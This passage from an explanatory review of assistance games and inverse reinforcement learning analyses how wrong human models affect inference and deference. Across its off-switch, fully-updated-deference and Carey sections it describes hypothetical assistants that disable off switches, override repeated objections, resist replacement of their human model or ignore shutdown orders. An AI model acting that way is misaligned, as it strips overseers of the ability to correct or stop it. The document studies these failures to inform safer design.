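To test this with real behaviour, the researchers collected flights from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. People tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect pilot and gradually mixed in more of the human behaviour. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, and no small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

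These conditions are favourable because the person's unknown preference was a single number in every test, and the human model improved by moving straight towards the truth. A designer trying to improve a model of a real person doesn't know which direction leads to the truth.

### Why other researchers find inference fragile

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that any error in the discount rate an observer assumes, however small, can leave the inferred reward function about as far from the true one as a reward function picked at random. Their 2023 paper, which treated every wrong answer as equally bad, had shown that the observer needs exactly the right rate to be sure of identifying the best course of action, but they had presumed that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct answer.

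Suppose someone walking home can stop at a friend's house on the way. Their wants then change, so that arriving at the friend's is worth 900 points more and leaving again is worth 1,000 points less. If they value a reward one step later at 0.9 of its full value, the two changes cancel out and they behave exactly as before. If they value it at 0.89, the stop becomes 10 points more attractive, which might outweigh everything else they care about. An observer that assumes a rate of 0.9 can't tell the old wants from the new ones, however much behaviour it sees. But if the person's real rate is 0.89, the right advice depends on which wants they have.

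Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how the world responds to actions. For example, suppose a step to the right on an icy floor is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One person gets 1 point for any of these moves. Another loses 1 point for going straight and gets 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per step on ice, so an observer who mistakes a dry floor for an icy one can't tell the two people apart. But on a dry floor, where every step goes straight, only the first person wants to go right.

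Much of the apparent disagreement between these results and those of Hong and colleagues is about how to measure error. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing how they rank all possible courses of action. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They object that the distance between parameters can be misleading. Doubling the value of everything changes the parameters a lot without changing any decision, while a slight preference for cake and a slight preference for fruit have similar parameters but lead to opposite choices.

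Suppose a person's θ is −0.2, so they slightly prefer fruit. The model predicts that they will take cake 45 per cent of the time, but they take it 55 per cent of the time, so the assistant infers a θ of 0.2 and buys cake. The assistant is as wrong as it could be by Skalse and Abate's measure, but wrong by 0.4 out of a possible 2 by the measure that Hong and colleagues use. The person loses 0.2 per lunch, which they would hardly notice.

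In this case the distance between parameters is the better guide to the harm, but it isn't reliable in general. Hong and colleagues concede that some environments amplify small disagreements between reward functions, so they don't try to bound the person's loss. Skalse and Abate's distance does bound the loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst available results.

The papers also assume different things about people. Hong and colleagues assume that one value of θ fits the data best, which sets aside the theorem that any want fits any behaviour. Skalse and Abate reply that most real cases break this assumption, and that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds. Their theorems allow for every reward function, including one that gives a person 900 points for arriving at a friend's house and takes away 1,000 for leaving. They accept that ruling out such wants might restore some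 guarantees, as long as the designer doesn't also rule out the person's real wants.

Skalse and Abate study the worst case. Their guarantee fails if even one pair of reward functions violates it, even if the observer would do well with almost everyone. The encouraging bound from Hong and colleagues is an average over the data a person might produce, so the two sets of results are compatible. Small errors in a human model can do great damage unless something restricts what people might want or how they might behave, and we can't learn from mathematics alone how often real people fall into the bad cases.

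### When a wrong model is worse than none

Simulations give some idea of more typical cases, though the people in them are invented. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including random mistakes, overconfidence about controlling events, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. They placed the simulated people in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, and scored an observer by −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower scores are better. An observer that gave all 64 equal probability would score 4.2, and one that gave the true function a probability of one in a thousand would score 6.9.

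Observers that treated a biased person as noisily rational could have done better by ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping their prior. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a bigger one. The observer assumes the person considered both, and concludes that the person values the nearby reward almost as much as the bigger one.

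An approximate model of the bias often avoided this problem. In many cases, an observer given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Some short-sighted people plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, while others discount later rewards too steeply. An observer that modeled either kind as the other still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Skalse and Abate prove that a slightly wrong discount rate can ruin an inference, but in these random worlds a roughly correct model of someone's short-sightedness usually helped.

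A correctly modelled bias can be informative, as with the over-optimistic person near the hole. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, an observer who knew that the driver planned only three steps ahead typically gave the true preferences a probability of about one half. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, that probability was about one quarter, no better than guessing, because drivers with different preferences drove in much the same way.

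### People who are still finding out what they like

The simulated people so far knew what they wanted. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who are still learning what they want. In each of 50 rounds, a simulated person asks for one of four options. The assistant provides that option or a different one, and the person then finds out whether they liked it. The assistant sees only what the person asks for. The person is like someone trying the dishes at a new canteen while an assistant places the orders.

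The researchers trained an assistant for each way of learning, and another for a person who already knows which option is best but asks for a random one 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how much each assistant changed the number of successes over 50 rounds, compared with no help.

| How the person chooses | Assistant has the right model | Assistant thinks the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
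| Best option so far, with 10 per cent random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that are promising or little known | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost as well as possible | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed the person already knew what they liked left them worse off than no help in every case but one. Both figures in the bottom row are negative because the person in that row needed no help and the training method was imperfect.

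This happens partly because mistakes made while learning can reinforce themselves. A person who finds a fairly good dish early may keep asking for it. An assistant that assumes the most frequent request is the favourite will keep ordering it, so the person never discovers the better dish. Chan and colleagues prove that this pair can stay stuck forever. When they let the assistant choose whether to act or let the person act, an assistant with the right model made the person try everything, watched what they chose, and then settled on the apparent favourite.

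This error is easy to make, but it is not small. The person in the top row and the person the assistant imagines both choose what they think is best and occasionally choose at random. They differ only in whether they know from the start which option is best. An assistant with the wrong model of how the person in the top row learned also made that person worse off, but by less.

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) considers an algorithm that decides which medical tests a doctor will see, where the doctor learns from the algorithm's choices. In one example, three tests deserve weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in a diagnosis, but the doctor gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The doctor's average squared error is 0.14 with no tests and 0.0925 with only the second and third. An algorithm with no model of the doctor would order all three, which raises the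 error to 0.2525, worse than with no tests.

Small errors about this doctor do little harm. The first test misleads the doctor if they give it a weight above 0.6, so an algorithm that estimates the weight at 0.7 instead of 0.8 will still leave it out. The third test helps if the doctor's weight is below 0.2. An algorithm that estimates the weight at 0.21 will wrongly leave the test out, but this adds only 0.0075 to the error. Noti and colleagues show more generally that the algorithm can tolerate larger errors in its model when the available tests differ widely in value.

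However, an algorithm could know exactly what the doctor believes today and still serve them badly. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. Ordering all three tests gives a loss of 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that. Ordering only the second and third gives a loss of 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns the first test's weight. After three patients, ordering all three tests has the lower total loss.

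*AssistanceZero* reports a larger comparison in a building game. The researchers trained assistants with eight different human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play, and the worst from models of people who play as well as they can, with or without random errors. The partners were still simulated, but the result agrees with the earlier warnings about assuming rationality.

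### Whether to treat actions as messages

An assistant also has to decide whether the person is trying to teach it something. Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and sees someone take the pavement. If people who are allowed on the grass use it half the time, this is weak evidence that the grass is forbidden, and a robot that started out undecided will still think there is a one in three chance that it is allowed. But if the robot believes the person is teaching, it will assume they would have walked on the grass if that were allowed, and conclude that the grass is forbidden.

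Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse. A literal robot assumes that people simply pursue their goals, while a pedagogic robot assumes that they choose their actions to teach it. They prove this ranking for any game with a shared payoff, from best to worst:

1. a teaching person with a pedagogic robot;
2. a teaching person with a literal robot;
3. a non-teaching person with a literal robot;
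4. a non-teaching person with a pedagogic robot.

The proof is short. The pedagogic robot responds optimally to a teacher, and the literal robot to a non-teacher, so each person does at least as well with the matching robot as with the other. With a literal robot, a teacher also does at least as well as a non-teacher, because teaching is meant to get better results from that robot. So expecting lessons from someone who isn't teaching is never better than missing lessons from someone who is, and can be much worse.

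They then used data from 60 people who had walked through grids where tiles of some colours lost them points. The experimenters had told some of these people that another person would learn from their route, and had also paid those people for the learner's score. With these teachers, the literal robot identified the dangerous colours slightly more often than the pedagogic robot, but the difference was not significant. With simulated teachers, the pedagogic robot did better, as the theorem requires. The real teachers evidently didn't teach as the pedagogic formula predicted, and the literal formula fitted 30 per cent of them better.

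Milli and Dragan tried to repair the pedagogic robot with a model that mixed teaching and ordinary behaviour. It predicted people's moves far better, but the robot's guesses about the tiles did not improve. They also construct an example in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another does, yet gives a lower probability to what the person actually wanted (0.125 against 0.148). The bound on the damage therefore offers a designer limited reassurance, because a better predictive model lowers the largest possible error but the actual error can still go up. A language model would probably predict people better than any of these formulas, but its guesses about what they want could still be worse.

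*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a paper from 2026, defends the pedagogic robot with an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. The person wants the shape that needs a block at the side next, but the robot gives this shape a probability of only 0.25. For the other shape, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good next moves. When the person puts a block at the side, a literal robot reasons that half of the people who wanted the other shape would have done the same. It raises the probability of the right shape to 0.4, which is still below one half, so it finishes the wrong shape. If the robot's initial probability for the right shape is below one third, nothing the person does with that block can prevent this. A pedagogic robot treats the side block as a message and builds the right shape.

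According to the paper, pedagogic robots give people more control even when the model of the person is inaccurate. This doesn't change the ranking, which compares results averaged over everything people might want. When people aren't teaching, a literal robot does best on average because it usually builds the shape to which it initially assigned a higher probability. People lose out when they want something to which it initially assigned a low probability.

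## Whether an assistant with a wrong model still accepts correction

An assistant with a bad model of humans can become confident that a person wants something they don't. The person is then safe only if the assistant lets them overrule it. Defenders of the separation claim expect it to, because an assistant that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to leave the decision to them. They base this on a theorem about a small game with an off switch.

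### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an assistant would leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person;
- switch itself off;
- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or press the switch.

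Let U be the value of the action to the person. The person knows U, but the robot only has beliefs about it. Shutdown is worth 0 and acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's beliefs. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average:

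E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Asking is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it asks first, the person blocks the action when it would be harmful, and the expected value rises to 0.8.

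The robot gains from asking because the person's decision carries information about U. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only 0.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

The theorem still applies when the robot is almost sure the action is good, but the gain from asking is smaller. With a 1 per cent chance of harm, asking adds only 0.02. If the robot is completely sure, it neither gains nor loses by asking.

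### When the assistant doubts the person's judgement

Real people make mistakes, and sometimes an assistant should take this into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of asking for any pattern of mistakes:

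P(good) × P(person allows it | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(person allows it | bad) × average loss

Suppose the person in the example decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth 0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e, or 0.8 − 1.2e. This is less than 0.4, the value of acting at once, when e is more than one third.

The robot must take e, the person's error rate, from its human model. If the model puts e at 40 per cent, asking seems to be worth only 0.32, so the robot acts without asking and expects 0.4. But if the person really errs 5 per cent of the time, asking would have been worth 0.74, and the person loses 0.34. The opposite mistake leads to a smaller loss. If the model puts e at 5 per cent when it is really 40 per cent, the robot asks, and the person loses only 0.08.

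The kind of mistake the robot expects also matters. Its gain from asking in this example is

0.4 × P(person stops a bad action) − 0.8 × P(person stops a good action)

Asking someone who approves everything is pointless, but the robot loses nothing by asking. It has a reason to bypass people only if it expects them to block actions that would be good for them. The worrying models of people are therefore those in which objections come from confusion or weakness.

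The robot becomes less willing to ask the person as it grows more confident that its action is harmless, much as it does when it believes the person often errs. If it estimates a 20 per cent chance of harm, it still asks when it believes the person errs up to a third of the time. If it estimates a 1 per cent chance, it stops asking when it believes the person errs more than about 2 per cent of the time.

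Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied noisily rational people, who make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from asking = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and its slope π′(U) measures how strongly their decision responds to the action's value. P(override) is the probability that they go against the robot's best guess. The robot therefore asks the person when it is uncertain and their decisions reflect what is good for them. It doesn't ask when its best guess is strongly for or against the action and the person seems likely to overrule it without good reason.

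Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. Their robot learns a person's taste in risotto from the person's choices between recipes, and the person may pick the worse of two recipes that are close in quality. They found that the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

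### How evidence can outweigh objections

The assistant that misread the cake eater starts out uncertain, as the theorem requires, but its wrong model of the person soon makes it overconfident. After the person has eaten seven cakes and three pieces of fruit, the assistant puts the odds at 55 to 1 that they want cake. In fact, they want to eat healthily but often give in to temptation.

Suppose the person tells the assistant to stop buying cake, and the assistant gives each objection the same weight as a choice of fruit. Each objection divides the odds by about 2.7. Four objections bring the odds back to even, and the fifth puts them in favor of fruit. After 100 days at the same ratio, the assistant has seen the person choose cake 40 more times than fruit, so the person has to object 41 times.

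They also have to stop eating cake while they object. Otherwise, every ten days add the weight of four more cakes, and they must object more than four times in that time to make any progress.

A designer could make objections count for more. If each objection counted as much as ten choices of fruit, one would be enough after ten days, but the person would need five after 100 days and 41 after 1,000, because the assistant keeps accumulating evidence that it misreads. With the correct human model, the growing evidence would lead the assistant in the right direction, and the person would have little to object to.

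This assistant stops deferring long before the odds reach 55 to 1. In its model, people choose what they don't want 27 per cent of the time, so it gives the person's own decision about today's shopping a 73 per cent chance of being right. Once it is more than 73 per cent sure of what they want, it prefers its own judgement. That happens as soon as it has seen two more cakes than pieces of fruit. It could still ask the person and then decide for itself, but at odds of 55 to 1 no single answer would change what it buys, so it gains nothing by asking.

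In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons an AI system might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. The cake assistant illustrates the second reason. It values information and takes account of every objection, yet the person can hardly correct it.

### Fully updated deference

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information, which the paper acknowledges is an important limitation. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

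*Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation, turns this into a general objection. Suppose an assistant thinks that people want one of three things, that each is equally likely, and that no outcome serves more than one of them. If it picks one and pursues it, it can expect to achieve a third of the possible value. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want on their own and achieve, say, 0.6 of that value, so shutdown is better than guessing. But the assistant could do better still by staying on, studying people until it knows what they want, and then pursuing that. If the delay loses 0.05 of the value, it would achieve 0.95.

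An assistant that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it usefully can. It can also predict this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

If the assistant correctly learns which of the three things people want, they benefit, since 0.95 is better than 0.6. But if they want a fourth thing that isn't on its list, it will settle on one of the three and may achieve nothing of value to them. They would have been better off switching it off, but by then it assigns no value to letting them do so.

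The essay considers some ways to repair the design and finds a problem with each. A designer could make people's behaviour uninformative about what they want, so that the assistant cannot learn too much. But this would also remove the assistant's reason to defer, which depends on expecting people to act on what they want. Alternatively, the designer could give the assistant a doubt that no evidence can resolve. But as Russell also argues, a machine averages over the possibilities, so such a doubt gives it no reason to defer.

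People can't easily repair the learning process afterwards either, because the assistant has a reason to protect it. Suppose someone offers to replace the cake assistant's human model with one that allows for temptation. The assistant can predict that it would then buy fruit, and since it is already convinced that the person wants cake, it expects the change to make that person worse off.

The essay suggests that an assistant would need to believe its own reasoning about what people want is flawed, even after taking that belief into account. Nobody has shown how to build this. A system that finds a flaw in its reasoning normally corrects for it and then trusts the result.

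Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes Russell's replies and Yudkowsky's responses. Russell objects that the argument requires an assistant that is completely certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero. An assistant with a reasonable prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep watching. It would even ask before it continued to watch, unless it was sure that watching was harmless. Russell adds that a small error needn't matter, because people will probably still do far better than they would on their own if the assistant's final goal gives them 99.9 per cent of what they could have had.

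Yudkowsky answers that an assistant stops exploring when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen well before the assistant is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from what they value.

Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much it helps to have a machine learn what people want. Russell compares this to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is much easier than guessing the root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but points out that an assistant with a faulty rule still wouldn't let anyone correct it.

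Astral Codex Ten concludes that Russell is right if the assistant can't end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want, and Yudkowsky is right if it can. The cake example suggests that, for practical purposes, it can. That assistant began with a probability of one half for the truth, and its human model drove this almost to zero. So Russell's condition for this failure, that the prior must exclude the truth, is too strict. Russell could reply that the assistant should also consider several human models, which helps if one of them is about right. Yudkowsky's claim that every rule we can state would lead to disaster is much stronger than the argument supports, because the argument shows only that an assistant with a wrong model may refuse correction, not how wrong the model is likely to be.

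A designer could limit the assistant's confidence. If the assistant could never be more than 90 per cent sure of anything, three objections would change the cake assistant's mind however long it had been watching. But it would also ignore good evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

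### Orders, missing features and a warning sign

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order in each round and can either obey or do something else. The person giving the orders sometimes makes mistakes. They prove that if the robot has a correct model, infers what the person wants from all the orders so far, and acts on its average estimate, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes people make, the more they eventually gain from a robot that sometimes disobeys, although the robot also takes longer to learn what they want.

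Some simulated robots then received the wrong list of features, which are the aspects of an outcome that a person might care about. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the right list, but in the long run they still got the full benefit of judging better than the person.

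Adding a feature to a robot's model of what people want makes it more likely to obey, because the model can then account for more of their orders. Suppose a robot can set a heating system to 18, 20 or 22 degrees and is programmed to assume that people care only about warmth, so that they want either as much of it as possible or as little. If someone orders 20 degrees, the robot will never obey, because no preference it can represent makes that the best setting. In fact, the person likes warmth but is worried about the bill, which rises steeply at 22 degrees. A robot whose model also includes the bill can account for the order.

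Milli and colleagues also studied robots that misjudge how often people make mistakes. The effect of this error depends on how the robot estimates what the person wants. One method, the posterior mean, averages over the person's possible preferences, weighting each by its probability given the robot's prior and the person's orders. Another, maximum likelihood, ignores the prior and picks the preferences that make the orders most probable.

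Suppose a robot initially thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that someone prefers coffee, and the person orders tea. If the robot assumes that people order the drink they prefer 88 per cent of the time, the odds shift to about 1.8 to 1 in favour of tea, so it brings tea. If it assumes 73 per cent, the odds remain about 1.5 to 1 in favour of coffee, so it brings coffee. A robot that uses maximum likelihood brings tea either way. Milli and colleagues prove that the assumed error rate never affects what such a robot does, as long as its model of the human is otherwise noisily rational.

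Maximum likelihood therefore protects against a wrong error rate but not against the wrong kind of model. With maximum likelihood, the cake assistant would conclude that the person wants cake, no matter what error rate it assumed.

The same method provides a warning sign that features are missing. A robot that uses maximum likelihood will nearly always follow the first order it receives, because it can usually find some preference that makes a single order sensible. Milli and colleagues use this in a test. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had received. If it would have disobeyed too many of them, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it obeys every order from then on. Robots that used the test did better than those that didn't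 when features were missing, and just as well when they had the right features.

However, the cake assistant would pass this test, because an order for cake makes sense if the person wants cake, and an order for fruit makes sense if they want to eat healthily. The test only detects orders that fit no want on the robot's list, so it can't detect a mistaken view of how people fail to choose what they want.

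### A fault in the aim itself

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another fault the test would miss. Suppose a robot records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly throughout the trial period, but when it starts to choose for itself, it does the bad thing every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down.

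Carey's main example is a programming error in the reward function. The reward parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot maximises 2 + 52θ. This faulty robot rates the risky action above the safe one for either value of θ, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says.

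In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty, θ is 1, and the person loses 50. These cases lower the average by 2.5. Even if everything goes as well as possible in the other 95 per cent, the overall average is about −1.05, so the person would be better off without the robot.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Suppose the person can order a shutdown after the robot has started on the risky course but before the harm occurs. When θ is 1, the faulty robot expects 54 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, so it carries on. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action first. A working robot obeys and produces 1, while a faulty robot starts on the risky course and produces 0 because the person shuts it down. The average is now 0.9.

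This fault is in the robot's reward function, not in its beliefs about the person. The robot might be certain that θ is 1, and the more certain it is, the more it expects to gain from doing the harmful thing. According to the separation claim, that can't happen. A defender can correctly reply that a robot with the wrong reward function isn't playing an assistance game, because the rules give both players the same reward function. But then the claim is true by definition, and it offers no assurance about a machine whose programmers tried to implement the game and made a mistake.

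Hard-coding fails if the robot can take a route on which the off switch doesn't work, because the faulty robot will take it and the average becomes negative again. Carey considers two changes to the reward that might fix this. A large reward for shutting down makes even working robots shut down, so they produce nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by carrying on removes its reason to resist, but then any small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as another use for the switch's parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

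Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can check separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. He would also give the robot a slight incentive to keep the module. He thinks it is quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance framework. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise limits the case for deference to situations where the assistant has well-founded uncertainty about its goal and correctly models people as the source of that goal. An off switch is most useful when one of these conditions fails.

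### More rounds, costly questions and private knowledge

Even an assistant with the right aim and the right model of the human may have reasons not to defer. The original game has only one round, the person never makes mistakes, and the assistant can ask questions without penalty. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with relaxing the first and last of these assumptions.

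With more rounds, a robot that shuts down loses the chance to be useful later. When a person who never errs presses the switch, the robot learns that this particular action was a bad idea. But if 99 rounds remain and it expects to produce 0.8 in each by proposing other actions, shutting down means giving up about 79. Its expected value is higher if it does nothing for one round and then suggests something else. Letting the person also tell the robot to wait solves this problem. A faultless person would then order a shutdown only if the robot had nothing worthwhile left to offer, so the robot would have no reason to refuse.

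The assumption that the person never makes mistakes is also less plausible in a longer game, because a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. A robot that expects people to make more mistakes about longer plans will be least willing to defer on the longest ones, which matter most. It could ask about one small step at a time, but then it would have to ask very often.

Questions take up people's time. In the original example, asking a person who never errs gains 0.4, so the robot should act without asking if the interruption lowers the payoff by more than that. Most people would want this up to a point. A household robot that asked for permission before picking up each mug would be safe but nearly useless. Whether the robot asks on the right occasions depends on how well it judges its own uncertainty, and a wrong human model distorts that judgment.

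Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, also relax the assumption that the person knows everything the assistant knows. In their main example, someone wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only they know which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

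| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The overall average is then 1. The assistant can raise this to 1.75 by running the old code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asking only about the new code, which might crash the computer. The best strategy therefore includes sometimes acting without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant has the right aim and no false beliefs.

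Better communication can solve this problem. If the assistant could say which code it had, it could always ask, the person would always decide correctly, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it can tell the person everything it has observed. Partial improvements can have the opposite effect. In some of their examples, the assistant defers less when the person knows more or when it can send one more message. In a version of the file example with three operating systems, the assistant always asks a person who sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33.

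Given these results, it is harder for people to notice when an assistant's model of them is wrong. An assistant that acts without permission may have misjudged the person or may know something the person doesn't, and the two cases look the same from the outside.

### Correction in a single step

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* is more optimistic. A corrigible system lets people correct it, but the paper uses the word more narrowly, for a robot that people can steer with their next action, whatever it believed beforehand. In the paper's block-building example, the robot that treats the person's move as a message is corrigible in this sense. The paper calls this kind of robot pragmatic, whereas Milli and Dragan call it pedagogic.

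The paper proves that this works perfectly in games where every goal has an action that signals only that goal and leaves the person no worse off for taking it. In the block game, each signal is also a correct move towards the shape the person wants. The players then do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start, and the robot's calculation is no harder than planning for a known goal. The paperclip game doesn't meet these conditions, because the person has only three choices to convey infinitely many values of θ.

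The proof also assumes that both players are fully rational, which makes the robot certain after one move. This is ideal if the robot reads the move correctly, but someone who wants the other shape and isn't trying to signal anything might put a block at the side half the time, since that move is as good as any other for them. The robot would then be certain of the wrong shape, and Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of exactly 1. A designer can avoid this by assuming that people are only noisily rational, which leaves the robot some doubt. Even so, if the robot draws strong conclusions from each action, only people who use the signals it expects can steer it easily. Others may need several more moves to correct what it concluded from the first.

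## Whether the fixed aim survives in a trained assistant

The assistants in these theorems calculate the best action from a reward function written into them. Developers build most modern AI systems differently. They start with a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable settings. They then train it by reinforcement learning, which means letting it act, scoring the results and changing the settings so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The reward function that produces the scores is part of the training program rather than the network, and developers can delete it once training ends.

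An assistance game supplies the **training objective**, the quantity that training increases. The **learned aim** is whatever the finished network steers towards, including in situations it never met in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right through each level. As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, both aims produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training does not favour either one.

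By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any want fits any behaviour. Developers who watch a network help people therefore can't tell from that alone what it wants, just as an assistant can't tell what someone wants by watching them eat cake. Researchers also still lack a principled account of how an agent's training history determines what it will pursue elsewhere. To investigate this, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied over 100 ways of training agents on a series of tasks and tested the agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

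### Helping to build a house

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* describes one with about 10⁴⁰⁰, set in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft. A player and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten kinds of block, including air. Only the player sees the blueprint, which is θ. Both gain a point when either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose one when either makes a mistake. The assistant can dig the foundations knowing very little about what the player wants, but it needs to know much more to add the decorations.

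The researchers first trained the assistant with a standard reinforcement learning method, and it learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points. The player's moves also changed the shared score, which made it hard to learn which of the assistant's moves had helped. The researchers then tried scoring the assistant only for its own moves, which helped a little but gave it a reward separate from the player's. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

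Their solution was to separate prediction from action. The network produces four things:

- a probability for each kind of block in each cell of the finished house;
- a prediction of the player's next move;
- an estimate of the points still to come;
- a suggestion for the assistant's own move.

The assistant uses these to plan, with a method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go. It imagines making a move, draws a likely reply from its prediction of the player, and works out the expected points as

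Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × P(θ | h)

where h is everything that has happened up to and including the imagined moves. After many such simulations, it picks a move that turned out well. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves that planning favoured and to predict the true blueprint, which the training program knows.

The assistant practised with a simulated player, so the researchers needed a model of how people play. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included an expert helper, and compared eight models. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80 per cent of the house. Models that played as well as they could had finished at least 99 per cent, while the best imitator of the recorded moves had finished only 41 per cent because its small errors built up. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 75 per cent. The pure imitator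 was slightly better at predicting individual moves, but the researchers used the combined model because it led to better assistants.

They then compared three ways of training an assistant. The table gives averages over 1,000 games with the simulated player, who completed about nine tenths of the house in every case.

| Assistant's training | Blocks the player placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
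|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | – |
| Predicting players' moves | 240 | 2% |
| Predicting moves, then copying an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| Playing the assistance game | 179 | 26% |

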